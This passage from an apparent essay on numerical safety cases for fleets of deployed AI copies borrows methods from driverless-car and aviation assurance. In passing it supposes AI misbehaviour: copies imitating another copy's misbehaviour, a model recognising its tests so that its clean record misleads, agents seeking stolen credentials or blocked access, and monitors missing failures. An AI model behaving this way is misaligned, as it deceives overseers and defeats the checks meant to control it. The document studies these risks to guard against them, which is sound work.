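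It may be easier to make the group smaller. If the AI stopped and asked a person for help with 99% of conflicted tasks, only 1,000 a year would remain, and the bound would fall from three failures to 0.03. That assumes the remaining tasks are no riskier than the others, which is doubtful because the AI would probably miss the subtlest conflicts.

The developer would also have to show that the restriction works. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of driverless cars, and William Widen, of the University of Miami's law school, make this point about such cars in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). They argue that a developer cannot simply exclude a condition such as heavy fog from the safety case, because the car still has to avoid that condition and respond safely if it meets it anyway.

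### Contexts that nobody listed

Even a thorough assessment can be badly wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples. A list of contexts therefore needs an allowance for what it leaves out.

Suppose reviewers read 300,000 randomly chosen real sessions and find that every one belongs to a listed group. By the rule of three, up to one session in 100,000 could still belong to an unlisted group, or 10,000 a year. Since nobody has tested them, a cautious developer would count all 10,000 as possible failures.

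This works only if the developer defines ordinary use by its features. If "ordinary use" means everything else, every session will fit and the review will find nothing. Reviewers can also overlook a context that looks normal. They would classify a request to tidy mirrored folders as ordinary unless they knew mirrored folders were dangerous.

The rate at which new dangerous situations turn up is another useful sign. Waymo considers this rate when it assesses the risk of severe crashes, according to *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025). If an AI developer found a new group every week, its list would clearly be incomplete.

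### Shared causes and spread

If the developer ran all 300,000 tests on one afternoon with one version of the serving software, the tests would reveal little about shared causes of failure. They could miss the kind of problem Koopman and Widen describe, in which several robotaxis stopped in the street at once, reportedly because a nearby concert had overloaded the phone network.

For anything that many copies share, such as a software update, the developer can state how many copies it reaches and how quickly staff could cut it off. A fleet that handles a billion sessions a year handles about 2.7 million a day. If each update reaches only 1% of the fleet on its first day, and staff detect a serious fault within that day, a faulty update can affect at most about 27,000 sessions. Running two different models could also limit shared failures, but the developer would have to measure how often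 both fail together.

Measuring how failures spread between copies may take fewer tests than measuring rare failures. Suppose 100 other copies read each copy's notes. Researchers could plant a record of misbehaviour in a simulated fleet and count how many copies imitate it. If none of 600 independent readers did, the imitation rate would be at most 0.5%. Each failure would then cause at most 0.5 further failures on average, so spread would at most double the total number of failures. This result would apply only to the planted record, and a more persuasive one might spread further.

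### Harm and the total

Suppose a failure costs at most $10 in ordinary use, $1,000 on a long task and $10,000 on a conflicted one. If the developer divides its tests in proportion to use, the 10,000 possible failures could all be on conflicted tasks and cost $100 million. If it gives each group the same number of tests, the worst case is about $300,000. The clean result is then consistent with 30,000 ordinary failures or 300 on long tasks, but not both, and a mixture would cost no more. The developer could reduce the worst case to about $208,000 by dividing the tests in proportion to each group's number of sessions multiplied by its cost per failure.

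The allowance for unlisted contexts can outweigh everything else. If each of those 10,000 sessions could do $10,000 of damage, they would add $100 million. The developer therefore needs to limit access by default, so that a copy can do more than $10 of damage only on a task that the software has recognised and a person has approved.

Finally, suppose a faulty update makes all 27,000 sessions it reaches fail. At the fleet's average cost of $20.80 per failure, those failures would cost about $570,000. If the developer expects one such update every ten years, it should add $57,000 a year to the expected cost of failures.

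| Source of damage | Expected damage a year, at most |
|---|---|
| Failures in the three groups | $300,000 |
| Unlisted contexts | $100,000 |
| Imitation by other copies | $400,000 |
| Faulty updates | $57,000 |
| Total | $857,000 |

This total is below $1 million, but it combines the results of the tests, the review of sessions and the imitation experiment, each of which has 95% confidence. The chance that at least one of them is wrong could be as high as 15%. For 95% confidence overall, each result needs about 98.3% confidence, which raises every bound by more than a third. The developer could still keep the total just below $1 million by testing 1,000 readers for imitation instead of 600. The total also assumes that imitators do no more damage than the copies they imitate.

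### Observations that would withdraw the claim

The developer should choose these observations before release, when it has less reason to explain them away. Suppose the argument allows an average of three failures a year on conflicted tasks. If that were the true average, seven or more would occur in only about 3% of years, so a seventh failure would be a sensible reason to withdraw the claim. If monitors catch only half of all failures, the fifth detected failure should be the trigger instead.

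Other observations would undermine particular steps:

- Conflicted tasks become 0.02% of use, which doubles the number of failures they could cause.
- Reviewers find a new group of risky contexts.
- A copy imitates another copy's misbehaviour in real use.
- A monitor turns out to have missed a whole category of sessions.

When a failure would be catastrophic, the trigger has to be a warning sign, such as a copy trying to use access that the system has blocked, because a count of failures would come too late.

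### Releasing a model in stages

After n sessions without a failure, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 3/n, so the next n sessions should produce at most about three failures on average. A developer that started with 10,000 clean tests and doubled the total at every stage would exceed a billion sessions after 17 doublings.

Aircraft makers also build confidence in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that Airbus A320s had flown more than 62 million flights, while flight tests before certification might provide only about 1,000. Those tests cannot justify confidence in a lifetime of flights, but together with other evidence they may justify confidence in six months of flights by a small fleet. Experience from those six months then supports confidence in the next six.

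If one failure would be a disaster, three expected failures are too many. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how many more sessions an assessor can justify when the aim is no failures at all. The number depends on how confident the assessor was, before release, that the system had no dangerous faults. To be 95% confident that the next n sessions will be free of failures, the assessor must have started out 82% confident. An assessor who started out 7% confident can justify only n/25 more sessions.

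Few people could honestly claim 82% confidence that a language model has no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues consider such claims plausible only for very simple systems.

A growing fleet also reaches the limit of what the evidence supports sooner. In one of their examples, five vehicles run for two years without an accident, and the assessor's initial confidence is high enough to support five times that much further operation. That would cover ten more years with the same five vehicles, but only about ten months if ten new vehicles join every month.

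The calculation assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. Bishop and colleagues warn against using a summer's driving to predict winter safety. The AI fleet likewise needs a separate record for each group. A million clean sessions would include only about 100 conflicted tasks, so they would support a safety claim about only 100 or so more of those tasks, regardless of how many photographs the model had sorted correctly.

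In *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), a talk abstract, Koopman argues that relying on clean operation exposes the public to undue risk, and that phased releases of updates have the same problem. He suggests building confidence through the safety case instead. His objection is strong where a single failure could be catastrophic, but for smaller harms a staged release is clearly safer than releasing the same model to everyone at once.

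### Updating the case after a failure

Engineers expect a safety case to last from the start of development until the system is retired. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises AI safety cases for concentrating on the decision to deploy. This focus is a particular problem for a fleet, because much of the evidence about rare contexts arrives only after release.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that favours keeping a test failure in the record after the fault is fixed and assuming that the fix changed nothing. This is more cautious than the obvious method, which is to start counting clean tests again from zero after the fix.

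Suppose the developer needs 100,000 tests of conflicted tasks without a failure and sees a failure on test 10,000. Starting again would take another 100,000 tests. If the developer instead counts the failure, it needs about 158,000 tests in total to reach the same bound, or 148,000 more. If the failure comes on test 90,000, counting it requires only 68,000 more tests, fewer than starting again. A cautious developer would run whichever number of additional tests is larger.

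Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to a machine-learning system may make its failure rate fluctuate without lasting improvement. Evidence from an older version remains useful if the developer can show that the new one is at least as safe. In a fleet, the new version has to be at least as safe for every group of copies, since retraining might improve behavior in ordinary use and worsen it on conflicted tasks.

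### Recording doubts that could defeat the argument

Numbers do not capture every reason to doubt a safety case. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) sets out a method that includes a systematic search for "defeaters", doubts that could overturn part of the argument. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, apply it to AI and describe three types. Each could affect the claim about conflicted tasks:

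- A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a tenth failure on conflicted tasks in one year.
- An *undermining* defeater casts doubt on the evidence, for instance because the judge model missed some failures in the tests.
- An *undercutting* defeater breaks the link between evidence and claim. If the model recognised the tests, its clean record would be accurate but would not support a claim about real use.

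Under this method, a claim counts as unsupported until somebody resolves the defeater affecting it, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim. Strong evidence about ordinary use therefore cannot make up for an unanswered doubt about conflicted tasks. The developer can answer the doubt, change the system, or, if the doubt is minor, record it as a risk that managers explicitly accept.

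Developers have a motive to overlook defeaters in their own work, so Barrett and colleagues recommend three rounds of challenge, one each by the team, colleagues outside the team, and external reviewers. They cite a missile defence system in which external reviewers found a risk of accidental launch.

One of their examples is a promise to take an AI offline within seven days of a new kind of cyberattack. Managers under pressure might not follow the emergency plan, because a shutdown would cost the company money. The same doubt applies to any list of observations that are supposed to make a company withdraw a claim.

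### Driverless cars and the people behind the average

Waymo's overall safety record is good. A study described in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police. IIHS is independent of Waymo, and its president restricted the conclusion to operation "on a limited scale".

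A fleet can be safer on average but more dangerous for some people. For example, driverless cars could cut total deaths from 100 to 50 while raising pedestrian deaths from 20 to 30. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) therefore recommends that a risk target account for who bears the risk.

Koopman and Widen give a possible example from San Francisco, where the fire department reported 74 incidents involving robotaxis. Eleven were in or near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district, so people there bore a large share of the incidents. The district also has unusually many emergency calls, which could explain the count even if each robotaxi trip there was no riskier.

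Waymo's twelve published criteria for releasing new software account for many of the differences between copies. Favarò and colleagues at Waymo describe separate assessments for severe crashes and for pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable people. The company also tests the software in groups of dangerous scenarios, each with its own minimum score. It can limit the fleet's total mileage, divide that mileage among cities, and suspend all or part of the service.

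However, averaging still happens within each group. In the collision-avoidance tests, Waymo compares the software with a model of an attentive human driver and scores each group of scenarios as a whole, so good results in some scenarios can offset bad ones in others. Waymo's paper does not include the minimum scores, so outsiders cannot judge how much offsetting the company allows.

Koopman criticizes Waymo for using its average safety record to answer complaints about a specific danger. In Austin, its cars repeatedly broke the rules around school buses. When a local television station asked about the latest violation, Waymo replied that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes with injuries to pedestrians than human benchmarks. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman objects that the violations had happened dozens of times and continued after at least two attempts to stop them. Although a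 low rate of pedestrian injuries is good evidence about the safety of pedestrians in general, it is weak evidence about the safety of children getting off a bus.

A similar dispute followed when a Waymo car hit a child near a school during morning drop-off. According to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Waymo estimated with a computer model that an attentive human in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour, considerably faster than the Waymo car did. Koopman replied that a careful driver would have slowed down earlier or taken another route. The comparison started too late, after the car had entered a risky situation at its chosen speed. An AI evaluator could make the same mistake by testing how well an agent handles stolen credentials without asking why it was looking for them.

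Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, argues that the public will judge cars crash by crash. That would be too strict as a safety rule, since even a much safer fleet will have some crashes that a human would have avoided. The US road safety regulator takes a more practical approach. According to Koopman and Widen, it looks for patterns of incidents linked to a particular behaviour or defect, and has not historically accepted a vehicle's better overall safety as an excuse for them. For an AI fleet, a pattern of failures in one kind of context could likewise justify withdrawing the safety claim for that context.

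### Objections to numerical safety cases

The most serious objection is false precision. Barrett and colleagues examined a small part of a safety case with seven uncertain components. To be 95% confident in that part's conclusion, a developer would have to be about 99.3% confident in each component. They doubt that anyone could justify such figures, and a full safety case has many more components. In an interview study they cite, *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), 13 of 19 practitioners had negative views of numerical methods and only one had a positive view.

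Probability estimates generated by AI can look more reliable than they are. Barrett and colleagues had 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini play different experts and estimate the probability that particular doubts were justified. Ten repetitions gave similar answers. For example, the copies put the chance that commercial incentives would discourage a shutdown at 67%, with a standard deviation of six percentage points. This agreement shows that the method is repeatable, but it doesn't show that the estimates are right, because copies of one model share many of its mistakes.

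Assuming that tests are statistically independent can also mislead. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that, after many tests without a failure, this assumption can give the highest confidence in the software's reliability that the assessor's beliefs allow.

These are good reasons not to trust the third digit of an estimate, or to treat a total of $857,000 as safely below $1 million, but they are weaker reasons to avoid numbers altogether. A verbal rating such as "very low" depends on similar judgements and gives readers no arithmetic to check. Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, recommend using its confidence figures mainly for comparisons. In the example, changing the allocation of tests cuts the possible failures on conflicted tasks from 10,000 to three, and no plausible error in the assumptions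 would reverse that.

Managers at Waymo combine numerical and qualitative results because, according to Favarò and colleagues, a fully numerical total of the company's risks is "not currently achievable". An AI developer could do the same, using numbers for test results and access limits, and written arguments about hidden goals.

Cost is another objection. If a long autonomous task cost $20 to run and check, 100,000 tests would cost $2 million, and the developer might have to repeat them for every major version. The largest companies could afford this, but a small one couldn't. Smaller developers could reduce the harm without any tests by limiting what their agents can access. Barrett and colleagues also suggest starting with the doubts that are most likely to be justified and cheapest to resolve, since one justified doubt may be enough to stop a release.

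Finally, a safety case can become paperwork. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) recall that a review highlighted this danger after the loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, in 2006. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argues that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* replies that a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. That is true of a good safety case, but a company under pressure to release a model may write a bad one. Outside reviewers and public conditions for withdrawal would make a bad one easier to spot.
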